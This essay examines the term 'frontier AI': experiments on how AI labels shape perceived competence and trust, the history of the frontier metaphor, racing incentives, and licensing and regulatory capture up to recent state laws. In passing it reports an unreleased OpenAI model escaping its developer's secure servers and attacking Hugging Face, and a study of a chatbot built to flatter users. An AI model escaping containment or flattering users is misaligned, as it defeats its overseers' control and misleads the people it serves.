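In the first study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, with no description of the system behind it. On the "machine competence" scale, which measured how capable and widely useful the system sounded, "artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01 out of 5, "algorithm" 3.74 and "sophisticated statistical model" 3.44. "Artificial intelligence" scored about half a standard deviation higher than "algorithm" and more than one standard deviation higher than "sophisticated statistical model". The choice of term accounted for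 18% of the variation in perceived competence and 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed.

The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. The name made no significant difference to these judgments. Ratings for the other terms differed from those for "artificial intelligence" by no more than 0.14 on a five-point scale, while ratings for the tasks differed by as much as 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

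The second experiment, with 622 people, described a decision at work made by either a human manager or a system with one of six names. In one story the system assigned a factory worker to check a machine part, and in the other it judged a call-centre worker by the content and tone of his calls. The table gives the average ratings for the six names.

| Name | Competence (1–5), first experiment | Trust in judging the worker (1–7) | Trust in assigning the work (1–7) |
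|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |

For assigning work, participants in the second experiment mostly put more trust in the names that had sounded more capable in the first. For judging a person, the order was almost reversed. "Artificial intelligence" came last, 1.2 points (about one standard deviation) behind "sophisticated statistical model", which had sounded the least capable. Each average in the trust columns comes from only 40 to 48 people, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The human manager scored 4.61 for judging the worker, well above every system.

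This counts against a simple version of the third premise. An impressive name can make a system sound more capable and also make people less willing to trust it, depending on the job. The job also mattered more than the name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about two and a half points higher for assigning work than for judging the worker.

"Sophisticated" is the closest term to "frontier" in these experiments, an admiring adjective attached to a technical noun. "Sophisticated statistical model" still ranked last for competence. But participants didn't rate "statistical model" without the adjective, so the noun may have lowered the rating a lot while the adjective raised it slightly.

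More recent experiments found that changing the wording had little or no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half got human-like wording, such as "how they think", and half got neutral wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, the 815 people in the final sample answered questions about loss of control, replacement of workers, safety testing, AI's overall effect on society, and who is responsible for AI's harms. The human-like wording made little or no difference to their views.

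Another 97 people in that total read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially. So warnings can change opinions in a single session, as Vinsel's argument requires. The experiment did not test whether readers became more inclined to buy the product or invest in its maker, which the argument also requires. Hou and colleagues also point out that wording might have an effect when repeated over months, which a single session would not detect.

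In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to agree with them. Telling them that it was an AI had no significant effect on how they saw it (less than 0.08 standard deviations on every measure). Warning them about its tendency to flatter users, or about the effects of such flattery, lowered their trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations and made them slightly less likely to say they would return. These warnings made the product less appealing, but they concerned a fault, whereas Vinsel's argument is about warnings that a product is too powerful.

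None of these experiments tests the word "frontier". Researchers could test it directly and cheaply by describing the same model to two groups, calling it a "frontier model" for one and a "general-purpose model" for the other, and asking how capable, safe and worth buying it seems. Even then, they would learn more about the public than about the people in the third premise. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less when people have specific information about a system, and a company choosing a supplier can read test results and try the model. An official with no technical staff may have less information.

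### A comparison that anyone can check

Defenders of the word reply, first, that it states a fact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it trails the best systems by a year or less across a wide range of benchmarks. Unlike a compliment such as "world-class", the label therefore has conditions that a company can fail to meet, and a company that meets them now will lose the label if it stops improving. Third Way, which names seven models as the frontier at the time of writing, stresses that the group is constantly changing.

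This reply answers the suspicion that the word is empty praise, but accurate descriptions can be flattering too. "Olympic champion", for example, is a factual title that still helps sell running shoes. The reply also applies only to uses that come with a definition. Someone could check Mistral's slogan against the benchmarks, but the name of OpenAI's platform contains no claim to check.

### Praise that brings obligations

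Defenders also point out that the word now makes leading developers easier to single out for regulation and outside scrutiny. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes a set of "frontier AI laws" that deal with catastrophic risk, which the statutes define as mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that society should build its safeguards at the frontier because it is probably least prepared there. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses its definition to identify the companies that should open their private records to outside auditors.

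The reply is reasonable but incomplete. It counts against the idea that the danger sense of "frontier" began as a marketing device, but a name can attract both rules and customers. A painkiller sold as "maximum strength" has a stricter warning, and people buy it for the strength. Companies can also use the word differently for different audiences. In policy papers "frontier" may come with talk of severe risk, while in advertisements it comes with none, so the obligations attach to one sense of the word and the sales pitch uses another. The reply defends lawmakers' use of the word but doesn't address its use in slogans.

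### Researchers who keep the word

The last reply is that people with no AI products to sell also use "frontier". Schuett, of GovAI, defines frontier AI, notes that "the term has also been criticized", cites Helfrich, and keeps using it without saying why the criticism did not persuade him. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which examines whether developers should have to present a structured argument that a system is safe, treats Helfrich's criticism in much the same way in a footnote. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) uses the term throughout and has a section on the limits of industry self-regulation. These works do not flatter developers. Schuett, for example, writes in the same article that frontier developers do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk.

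The three papers are not independent, however. Schuett and Markus Anderljung co-wrote both of the others, and both had worked on the July 2023 paper with laboratory staff. A better, more independent example comes from Ravindran and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who want India to stop equating progress with size but still write "frontier models" when they mean the largest and most capable ones. They use the word as a plain measure of scale, to identify models that most buyers don't need.

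The philosopher Seth Lazar also writes about "frontier" systems in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*. He thinks ethicists should try to foresee what such systems will do to society, provided they are humble about what they know and keep to futures that people can reasonably understand from the present. But he concedes that this means agreeing, to some extent, with the people who have the most money staked on AI's promise, and that it risks "lending credence to irresponsible marketing hype". Ethicists heard the same complaint about nanotechnology in the 2000s.

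Use by outsiders shows that "frontier" has a meaning apart from advertising, as it plainly does for Ravindran and colleagues, but it can't show that readers hear no praise in the word. *Views on AI aren't binary* argues that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests unintentionally, and Keller thinks that companies' vocabulary spreads because other people repeat it. If these critics are right, a researcher who adopts the word helps spread that praise.

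## The charge that the word carries images of conquest and racing

Many Americans associate the word "frontier" with the settlement of the West, and some critics think this makes it a bad name for a technology. They argue that the word suggests open land that belongs to whoever takes it, and that applying this picture to AI makes people readier to let companies take what belongs to others. A related argument is that the word makes developers hurry, because on a land frontier the first to arrive gets the best plot. Historians can show where these associations came from, but experiments are needed to test whether they change anyone's judgment, and the results so far are mixed.

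### Turner's frontier and its critics

*The Significance of the Frontier in American History*, which the historian Frederick Jackson Turner read in Chicago in July 1893, opened with a remark by the superintendent of the latest census that settlement in the West was now so scattered that no frontier line remained. Turner thought this marked the end of an era. He believed that an area of "free land", which shrank steadily as settlers moved west, explained how the United States had developed.

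In Turner's account, the wilderness was at first too strong for the settler, who gave up his European clothes and tools for moccasins, a birch canoe and a log cabin. The settler gradually changed the land in turn, and the result was "a new product that is American". Each move westward repeated the process, so Americans had to keep rebuilding their society from the beginning. Turner thought this had formed the national character.

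Turner contrasted the American frontier with the European kind, "a fortified boundary line running through dense populations". He also thought the United States differed from other nations, which had met and conquered other growing peoples as they expanded. But his own paper contains evidence that American expansion also meant fighting people who already lived on the land. He called the frontier "the meeting point between savagery and civilization", wrote that the "common danger" of the Indians had drawn the colonies together, and mentioned the wars that the United States Army fought in Minnesota, Dakota and the Indian Territory.

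In the 1980s a group known as the New Western historians made this objection central to their work. Patricia Nelson Limerick, the best known of them, called her 1987 book *The Legacy of Conquest*. Christianity Today's *What's So New About the New Western History?* (2000) explains that many in the group rejected the word "frontier" along with Turner's thesis, because the word implied that the land was uncivilized and open to white settlers when people with their own civilizations already lived there. The historian Elliott West told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that waves of migrants had been settling the region for at least 25,000 years.

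Limerick has said that if she achieves nothing else, she wants people to think twice before using "the f word", meaning "frontier". She told History News Network that her colleagues competed to write the longest text without it, and that Richard White was winning with a 644-page book. In Zócalo Public Square she also teased Turner for calling the word, his most important term, "elastic" and declining to define it sharply.

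Other scholars accept the criticism and agree with Limerick about the history, but still use the word. In *Explaining the emergence of land-use frontiers*, Meyfroidt, Abeygunawardane and colleagues (2024) use it for places where people are rapidly exploiting a resource, such as forest that ranchers are clearing for cattle. They call Turner's picture of "empty" land mistaken and harmful because it justified colonization and the eviction of indigenous people, but they think the concept helps explain how expansion and social change go together.

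### The metaphor in science

*Stop Calling Science a 'Frontier'* (Ceccarelli, 2014) reports that nearly every American president since Calvin Coolidge has claimed that his country has a special relationship with the "frontier of science". Leah Ceccarelli, a professor of communication at the University of Washington, had published a book the year before about how this metaphor affects the scientists who use it. In the book's introduction, excerpted as *Reimagining the Frontier of Science* (2014), she finds that the metaphor presents the typical scientist as a rugged man who works alone, takes risks, and competes to bring back riches from unclaimed territory. She also finds that it leaves out the international cooperation that much research now needs, and separates scientists from the public that pays for their work.

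Ceccarelli's most concrete case concerns the biologist E. O. Wilson, who wanted more research on endangered species in the Brazilian rainforest. Wilson described the work as "bioprospecting", a hunt for treasure. In an interview for UW Today's *New book explores frontier metaphor in science* (2014), Ceccarelli said that this made a fairly dull job of classification sound thrilling to American scientists. Brazilians heard it too, and feared that Americans would mine their "biological wealth" and claim the rights to any new drugs. They closed their borders to foreign biodiversity researchers.

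The case shows that a frontier metaphor can affect different audiences in opposite ways. It is less clear how much of the damage the metaphor did. Brazil had good reason to worry about drug patents regardless of what Wilson called his project, and in her book Ceccarelli claims only that his language "amplified" the resistance. Wilson also went well beyond using one word and built a whole story about prospectors around it.

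Ceccarelli also describes an attempt to reverse the metaphor. In his first speech on stem cell research, in 2001, President George W. Bush presented the frontier as a line that scientists should not cross and the land beyond it as deadly. This worked for a while, but then his opponents used the traditional pioneer image to portray his attitude to science as un-American. UW Today quotes her explaining more simply that it stopped working because Bush dropped the new imagery after that one speech.

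This is the nearest precedent for the July 2023 definition of frontier AI by Anderljung and colleagues, which made danger part of the term's meaning. Making Science Public described their definition as replacing the call to go boldly where no one has gone before with a sign that reads "danger ahead". The post compared the word to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. The British government used the new meaning but dropped it within two months. This fits Ceccarelli's view that attempts to reframe the metaphor can be short-lived, although the danger sense has survived better among researchers than Bush's imagery did.

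### Complaints about the word and complaints about the industry

Helfrich attributes the harm to the language itself in the title of her paper, "The harms of terminology". Sanders and Schneier also attack the word in the title of their 2024 essay, but most of their complaints are about what companies do.

Some critics of the label call the frontier a "permission structure", a story that allows people to do what they would otherwise think wrong. Following Limerick and her colleagues, they treat westward expansion as an excuse that powerful people used to take what they wanted, and they draw several parallels with AI.

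One of these images is the gold rush. In 1840s California, miners trespassed on public land but could still stake private claims to the minerals they found and exploit the water there. Sanders and Schneier think internet companies have behaved similarly. Uber and Airbnb, for example, ignored local laws on taxis and hotels or found loopholes in them. They argue that AI companies are now testing how much rule-breaking society will accept, hoping the law can't keep up.

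Another is water, which settlers in the West fought over. "Data is like water for AI", they write, and the public is again letting private firms use a resource without much protest. When the essay appeared, companies had trained their models on copyrighted material with an untested legal justification and had faced no significant penalties, but in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The comparison is weak in one respect, because diverting a river leaves less water for the farms downstream, while copying a book doesn't use it up. The author still loses control over the work and perhaps income from it.

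They most fully develop the parallel with American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is different from other countries and need not follow the same rules. They note that America has the most computing power, investment and AI companies, as it once had the most room to expand. They fear a Cold War-style story of inevitable struggle with China, in which Americans feel entitled to use tools they would call dangerous in an enemy's hands. They add that if the United States does not regulate AI, European regulation starts to look like "unilateral disarmament".

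Most of these complaints would be just as strong if everybody had said "large models" from the start. The essay reports that OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, which included descriptions of murder and child abuse. That complaint doesn't depend on what the models are called, and neither do the complaints about copyright and about the companies' hope that an existing liability shield will protect them when their products cause harm.

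The claim that people tolerate such conduct because they think of AI as a frontier does depend on the word. The strongest version is in the summary that Jacobin printed under the headline, which accuses technology companies of using their billing as frontiersmen to declare themselves "accountable to no one and no law". But Sanders and Schneier do not quote an AI company doing this. They mention "frontier AI" only briefly, and mainly discuss the broader idea that AI as a whole is humanity's next frontier.

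Their historical argument also has a timing problem. Turner read his paper after the frontier had closed, so his thesis can't have caused the conquest of the West, though it may have helped to justify what came next. Sanders and Schneier point out that Theodore Roosevelt, whom they count among those Turner influenced, used the frontier to argue for expansion across the Pacific. If AI follows this pattern, the companies act first and the flattering story about their behaviour comes later, though it might still make their next step easier.

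They propose decent employment for the people who label data, a public alternative to corporate AI, and perhaps caps on profits, but not a new name for frontier AI. They even use the frontier image themselves to argue for regulation, warning that without legislation American AI looks like "the Wild West".

### A prize for the first to arrive

The argument about racing requires only that people rushing towards the land expected to keep what they reached first, whether or not the land was empty. The clearest case is the Oklahoma land run of 1889, when tens of thousands of settlers waited at a line for a signal at noon and then raced to claim plots. Some, known as "sooners", had sneaked across early and hidden.

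Limerick thought Western films missed how much of the story of the West was about property. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisionist Historian Lassos the Mythic West*, she wrote that John Wayne should have played a surveyor, a speculator or a claims lawyer.

Research on present-day land frontiers supports the idea that expectations can start a rush. Meyfroidt and colleagues argue that new frontiers emerge partly because people anticipate profits there, and that unusually high profits then keep the frontier active. At least a third of tropical deforestation driven by agriculture is on land that never goes into recorded production, partly because of speculation and ownership disputes.

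A small calculation shows how a similar expectation could affect an AI developer. Suppose a company could spend another month testing a model, and that the tests would save it an expected $H$ in accidents and lawsuits. During that month a rival might release a similar model first, with probability $q$, and coming second would cost the company $V$. Testing is worth the delay if

$$H > qV$$

With $H$ at $10 million, $q$ at 10% and $V$ at $50 million, the expected cost of delay is $5 million, which is less than $H$, so the company runs the tests. If its managers believe that the first to arrive takes the whole market, they may put $V$ at $200 million. The expected cost of delay is then $20 million, which is more than $H$, and they skip the tests. Talk of a race would mainly raise $q$, by making managers think rivals are close behind, while the image of a land rush would raise $V$. The calculation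 leaves out any harm to other people that the company would not have to pay for, so even a company that tests may be testing too little.

Once one family owns a plot of land, another can't, but a company can still sell access to a model with the same abilities as a competitor's. The Frontier Model Forum's launch definition did make the frontier rather like a single plot, since only one model could exceed all the others, but its later definition allows for several. Companies do compete for some things that only one of them can have, such as a particular researcher or a scarce shipment of chips, so being early helps, though usually less than the image of a land rush suggests.

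Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the best-known warning about racing language in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. They treated the dangers of an actual race, and of somebody winning it, as separate problems. The warning applies to "frontier" only if the word makes people think of a race, and it suggests one much less directly than "AI race" or "arms race" does.

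Daniel Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), a project with the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, is the largest study of such language. Stone collected more than 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of the sample comes from committee hearings, where politicians, companies, officials and campaigners discuss the same questions. He used social media comments on these proceedings for the public's views.

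Stone sorted the language into 22 "narrative frames", which divide into 48 smaller narratives. He had built the frames from a database of common English metaphors and more than 100 articles. A frame is a metaphor together with the words that extend it. In one of his examples, a speaker in the European Parliament describes AI progress as a "steady stream" that "erodes" boundaries and calls for plans against a "deluge". These words all belong to a natural disaster frame. Stone thinks a frame persuades people only if it makes clear who is doing what and why, and he points out that this one leaves out who caused the flood.

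Four frames dominated the sample: Journey, War, Building, and a more specific kind of journey that he calls Journey-Race. Different groups preferred different ones.

| Speakers | Frames they used most |
|---|---|
| Political leaders | Building, Journey, War |
| Legislators | War, Journey, Machine |
| Campaigners and academics | War, Journey, Ecosystem, Building and many others |
| Civil servants | Journey |
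| Technology companies | Journey-Race |
| The public | War, Mythical, Machine, Transaction |

In the race frame, everyone should want the prize, and the race has already begun. The public's role is to cheer for its champion. Rules serve to make the winner legitimate, and nobody asks whether to race at all. Stone's example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who used the language of a race to ask American senators for safety measures. He told them that testing should happen at "regular checkpoints" as companies "race to be the first".

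Stone draws a further conclusion that his evidence supports less well. He thinks campaigners describe AI as a war without naming a convincing enemy, so the public settles on a foreign power such as China and wants its own companies to win, and the industry's view of the world prevails. But the race frame is not among the four he lists as most common with the public. He also infers from the consistency of companies' language that they choose it deliberately, but witnesses with similar interests, answering similar questions, might well sound alike without a plan.

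The study offers only indirect evidence about the label itself. Companies do describe AI as a race, at least to legislators, which makes it more likely that their audiences hear "frontier" that way. But the word could equally suggest the furthest point of a journey or the front line of a war. Stone does not show that it encourages one reading over another, and companies could keep describing AI as a race without ever using the word.

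### From open edge to fence

The geographer Stephanie Wakefield made almost the opposite complaint in *Frontier Panic*, a July 2026 essay for Palladium Magazine. Sanders and Schneier worry that companies can use the idea of a frontier to justify doing as they like, while Wakefield thinks safety policy has turned the frontier into a place people need permission to enter.

Wakefield writes that "frontier model" at first simply meant a cutting-edge system. Around 2023, laboratories and governments began using it for a category of dangerous object, comparable to an atomic bomb, that only experts at AI companies and safety organisations could manage. She traces this way of thinking to climate policy. Johan Rockström, a scientist who proposed limits within which humanity could safely operate, once compared the danger to standing at the edge of Victoria Falls, and said there was a fence upstream.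 Wakefield replies that people travel from all over the world to stand at that edge. She argues that new forms of art and technology come from direct contact with what is new, and that early guardrails can prevent them from appearing.

Wakefield likes the idea that Limerick wanted historians to abandon. She uses Turner's account of settlers who changed the wilderness while it changed them, and she calls "the loss of the frontier" the greatest threat to America. Two days later, James Pethokoukis (2026) took up a similar theme in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* and accused the "AI safety establishment" of "printing the permission slips".

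In Turner's terms, her complaint is that policymakers have replaced the American frontier of free land with the European frontier, a fortified boundary. She is right that the July 2023 definition made danger part of the word's meaning, but wrong to treat this as settled usage. She quotes the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month definition and then says that a frontier model has to be dangerous, but that definition only compares models with one another.

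Her suggestion that the danger is mostly a matter of storytelling is also hard to reconcile with her opening, which describes an incident that a change of vocabulary would not have prevented. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of the company's secure servers that month and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The history she cites supports her argument less than she thinks. She recalls that eastern governments tried and failed to limit settlement. Turner gives an early example, the British king's proclamation of 1763, which forbade settlers to go beyond the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic. It reserved the land beyond for the Indians who lived there, and though settlers saw it as a barrier, it protected those Indians for a short time. Anyone who wants to remove a limit on AI should likewise ask whom it protects.

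Wakefield also hopes for a frontier that belongs to ordinary people, such as a teenager experimenting with a small computer at home. Meyfroidt and colleagues distinguish frontiers opened by many small settlers, who rely mainly on their families' labour, from corporate frontiers, which attract large amounts of capital but relatively few people. Training the most capable models resembles the corporate kind because it costs so much. Removing the safety rules would not by itself give the teenager the computing power to train such a model, though it might let her use models trained by others more freely. Sanders and Schneier, who want public access to models that anyone can build on, would agree with Wakefield that such use is desirable.

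### Do metaphors change what people think?

If the word can annoy both people who want more regulation and people who want less, perhaps it has no consistent effect on anyone. In a well-known series of experiments on the effects of metaphor in 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, then at Stanford, gave people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. The statistics were the same for everyone, but one version described crime as a beast and the other as a virus. As Stone retells it, about 500 people took part. Those who read the beast version were more likely to want police and prisons, while those who read the virus version were more likely to want social reform.

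If that holds in general, the critics of "frontier" are right that a metaphor can change which policy people prefer without changing any of the facts. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found that a single metaphorical word could be enough to change people's preference, and that few participants mentioned the word when they explained their choice.

In the experiments, the metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, or when people only thought about the word "beast" or "virus" in a separate task beforehand. It seemed to work by giving readers a way to organise the information that followed. A reader who meets "frontier AI" in a policy document usually gets a definition with it, and that definition may organise the information instead.

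Other researchers have had trouble repeating the crime study, which Stone presents as a clear success. In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers published four follow-up experiments. They added a version of the report with no metaphor for crime, and in two of the experiments they asked people for their views both before and after they read it. They found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whatever the wording. The original experiments could not have shown this because they had no neutral version.

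Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in a 2015 reply that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, so their old way of sorting the answers no longer worked well. In new experiments with updated materials, they found an effect again. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the effect look fragile. If it can vanish because opinion moved a little in a few years, we can't assume that it carries over from crime to AI.

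The comparison also favours the critics, because "beast" and "virus" are vivid words that suggest obvious responses. People hunt beasts and treat viruses, but they may settle a frontier, defend it or stop at it, and Turner, George W. Bush and Wakefield each had a different answer. A word that suggests so many responses is unlikely to push everyone towards the same one. That would fit the experiments by Hou and colleagues, in which human-like wording about AI hardly changed readers' opinions.

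A fair test of "frontier" would have to vary both the word and the text around it. A control group could read about "the most capable models", while three other groups read about "frontier models". The text could define these models by how they rank against other models for one group, define them by how dangerous they are for another, and talk of pioneers and unclaimed territory for the third. If only the group that read about pioneers differed from the control group in its views on regulation, the problem would be how speakers elaborate the metaphor, and the label itself would be mostly harmless.

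### Velcro, the census and a request to slow down

Defenders can say that the metaphor is dead, meaning that people no longer notice it, just as they don't think of bodies when they mention the "head" of a company. Everyday uses of "frontier" offer plenty of evidence for this. Limerick once found a popular science article titled "Velcro: The Final Frontier". Ceccarelli, who retells this, counted eight businesses with "Frontier" in their names within five miles of her home, including a bank and a laboratory that tests for trace metals. She takes such names as a sign that the myth is still strong, but they could equally show that the word now means little more than "new and exciting". The Chinese officials and researchers who used "frontier AI" in 2018 and 2019 were very unlikely to have been thinking of the American frontier.

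But a dead metaphor can regain its original associations. Wilson's Brazilian readers took seriously the frontier language that his American readers took for granted. Wakefield and Pethokoukis both started from the technical term "frontier model" and ended up writing about the spirit of America. The risk seems to depend on context. The Forum's 12-month definition doesn't mention land, and few people would think of the American West while reading it. The critics' charge fits speeches that add pioneers and a gold rush far better than it fits the definitions.

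Defenders can also correctly answer that "frontier" may mean a measured boundary, as in economics and scaling laws, without referring to settlers. But a measurement can still leave people out. The American frontier was also a measured boundary, defined in the census reports that Turner used as the edge of the area with at least two people per square mile. For most of the nineteenth century the census left out most Native Americans, so the line was precise but still treated inhabited land as unsettled. Similarly, a benchmark score does not record whose writing went into a model or who labelled the data. This criticism of measurements is fair, but it applies equally to the phrase "most capable models".

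When a word has both a technical and an exciting meaning, a company can use the exciting one in a speech and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues more broadly that the language of AI can mislead in ways "systematically advantageous to powerful actors". One of its examples is "bias", which makes discrimination sound like a technical glitch. "Frontier" could work in a similar way, but a critic would need examples of companies switching between its meanings to show that it does.

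The most direct evidence against the racing argument is a letter requesting a slowdown that has "frontier" in its title. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They sought "time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" (quoted in Wakefield). A copy of the list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub under the same title has 1,134 entries as of 28 July, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories and OpenAI 330, together about three-quarters of the total.

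These people work at the companies that would be racing, and the word did not stop them from asking for restraint. In their title, the frontier is a moving edge whose speed people can change, which is far from Turner's idea of the frontier as free land. Their example rules out any strong claim that people who think in terms of a frontier can only think of advancing.

A critic could still make the weaker claim that the letter's signatories asked for a slower race instead of asking whether to race at all. "Pacing" is also a running term, and runners pace themselves to finish, and usually to win. According to Stone, checkpoints and rules fit easily within the race frame as long as nobody questions the race. His example was the testimony of Amodei, who also signed the letter. Wakefield saw the same letter as part of a panic that was closing the frontier altogether.

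## The charge that the label confined regulation to a few firms

A third charge against the label is that talk of "frontier AI" has confined regulation to a few firms. When the head of a leading AI company signs a letter asking for help to slow down, some people suspect that he wants rules because they would suit his company. This suspicion is part of the charge, which combines two conflicting complaints.

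One complaint is that lawmakers who set out to regulate frontier models define them so narrowly that only a handful of companies have duties. A company just outside the definition has none, even if its model could do serious harm. The other complaint is that regulation benefits the companies it covers, because they help to write the rules and can afford licences, audits and paperwork that newcomers can't.

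If regulation is a burden, the first complaint implies that the label puts the leaders at a disadvantage, because their smaller rivals are exempt, while the second implies that the burden protects the leaders. Extending the rules to small developers would answer the first complaint but strengthen the second. Both complaints could still apply to one law if it exempted small companies and then placed a heavy burden on any that grew enough to challenge the leaders. A lot therefore depends on how heavy that burden is, and the July 2023 paper that started the argument raised the possibility of a very heavy one.

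### The licensing option

Anderljung and colleagues, who had made danger part of the definition of frontier AI, presented licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, as airlines, drug makers and banks do, whereas regulators usually punish a company after it has broken a rule. Their milder options were voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that could impose penalties.

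They described two kinds of licence. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a frontier model widely, and would get it by showing that it met the safety standards. A development licence would apply before training. They thought that a deployment licence might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before releasing them. A company might also never release a model and instead use it to produce inventions for sale. As precedents for such early control, they cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States, and the most dangerous germs and toxins, which most American holders have to register.

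Licensing already had support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee that May, and the July paper cites an April survey in which 70% of Americans supported advance official approval of certain AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious, writing that licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and could be excessive for the systems of 2023. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

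Anderljung and colleagues considered *regulatory capture*, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they should govern. A regulator that lacks expertise has to rely on the industry to explain the technology, so they recommended hiring experts, rotating staff between roles, and making former regulators wait before working for a regulated company. Expertise about the newest models is mostly inside private companies, and rules based on those companies' advice may favour them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted detailed input from academics and civil society before anyone put their proposals into practice.

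They also conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is expert, and that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. They wrote that governments would need powers to stop abuses of market dominance and should support wide access to low-risk systems. These precautions are reasonable, but a legislature could adopt licensing without them.

### Howard's objection and the accusation of capture

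Four days after the paper came out, Jeremy Howard published a long reply. Howard co-founded the research group fast.ai, and the July paper thanks him for feedback. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it.
2. The only way to make such a model "safe" is to keep it from the public and offer a restricted service instead, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.
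3. People with the full model can do far more than users of the service, and can build the next model faster.
4. Licensing adds to their advantage, because a newcomer has to ask permission before building anything as good as the leaders' models.
5. The board that grants permission becomes "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and an obvious target for capture.

Howard preferred to regulate how people use AI, particularly in high-risk fields such as medicine. He would also require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. He thought open models would make society safer because many more people could look for and counter threats.

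The second step goes too far because Anderljung and colleagues would have let a developer release a model without restriction if tests found no severe risk. They also wrote that open release "can be an important public good". Howard's conclusion therefore follows only for models that fail the tests. In those cases, a few companies would hold powerful models that nobody else could use freely.

Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does harm only when somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that argument, because the OpenAI model that carried it out was unreleased. He could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then a law about use would have to apply inside the laboratory, and he had objected to regulating development.

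The fourth and fifth steps are stronger. Howard estimated that training a leading model cost around $100 million, which he thought any of the world's two thousand largest companies could afford. But money doesn't help a company that is refused a licence or has to wait two years for one, so the subsidies that Anderljung and colleagues proposed wouldn't help either.

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. He thought licensing would crush innovation. In a post on X that month, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture, and warned that a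 small number of companies would control AI if they succeeded. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed.

Claims about motive are hard to test, and both critics had interests on the other side of the dispute. Meta was giving away its models and stood to lose if licences restricted open release. Claims about effects are easier to test because several American states have since passed laws.

### From a word to a test

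None of those laws requires a licence to train or release a model. California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, was vetoed. Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after the legislature agreed to change it. She had thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

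Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 (KPMG, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models should publish their safety plans.

California and New York use the same two tests. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, and whoever trains one is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies under the same control. Neither test measures how a model ranks or how dangerous it is, and the legislators used the number of training operations as a proxy for both of these senses of "frontier".

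The rule of thumb that training takes about $6ND$ operations shows where the compute threshold falls. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, so $N = 4 \times 10^{11}$, and suppose that its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, so $D = 4 \times 10^{13}$. Then

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 9.6 \times 10^{25}$$

which is just under the line, so in law this is not a frontier model. With 50 trillion tokens the total is $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, and it is one. The model crosses the line at about 42 trillion tokens, and there is no reason to expect its abilities to change sharply at that point. The formula is also only an estimate, so a developer this close to the line would have to count its operations properly.

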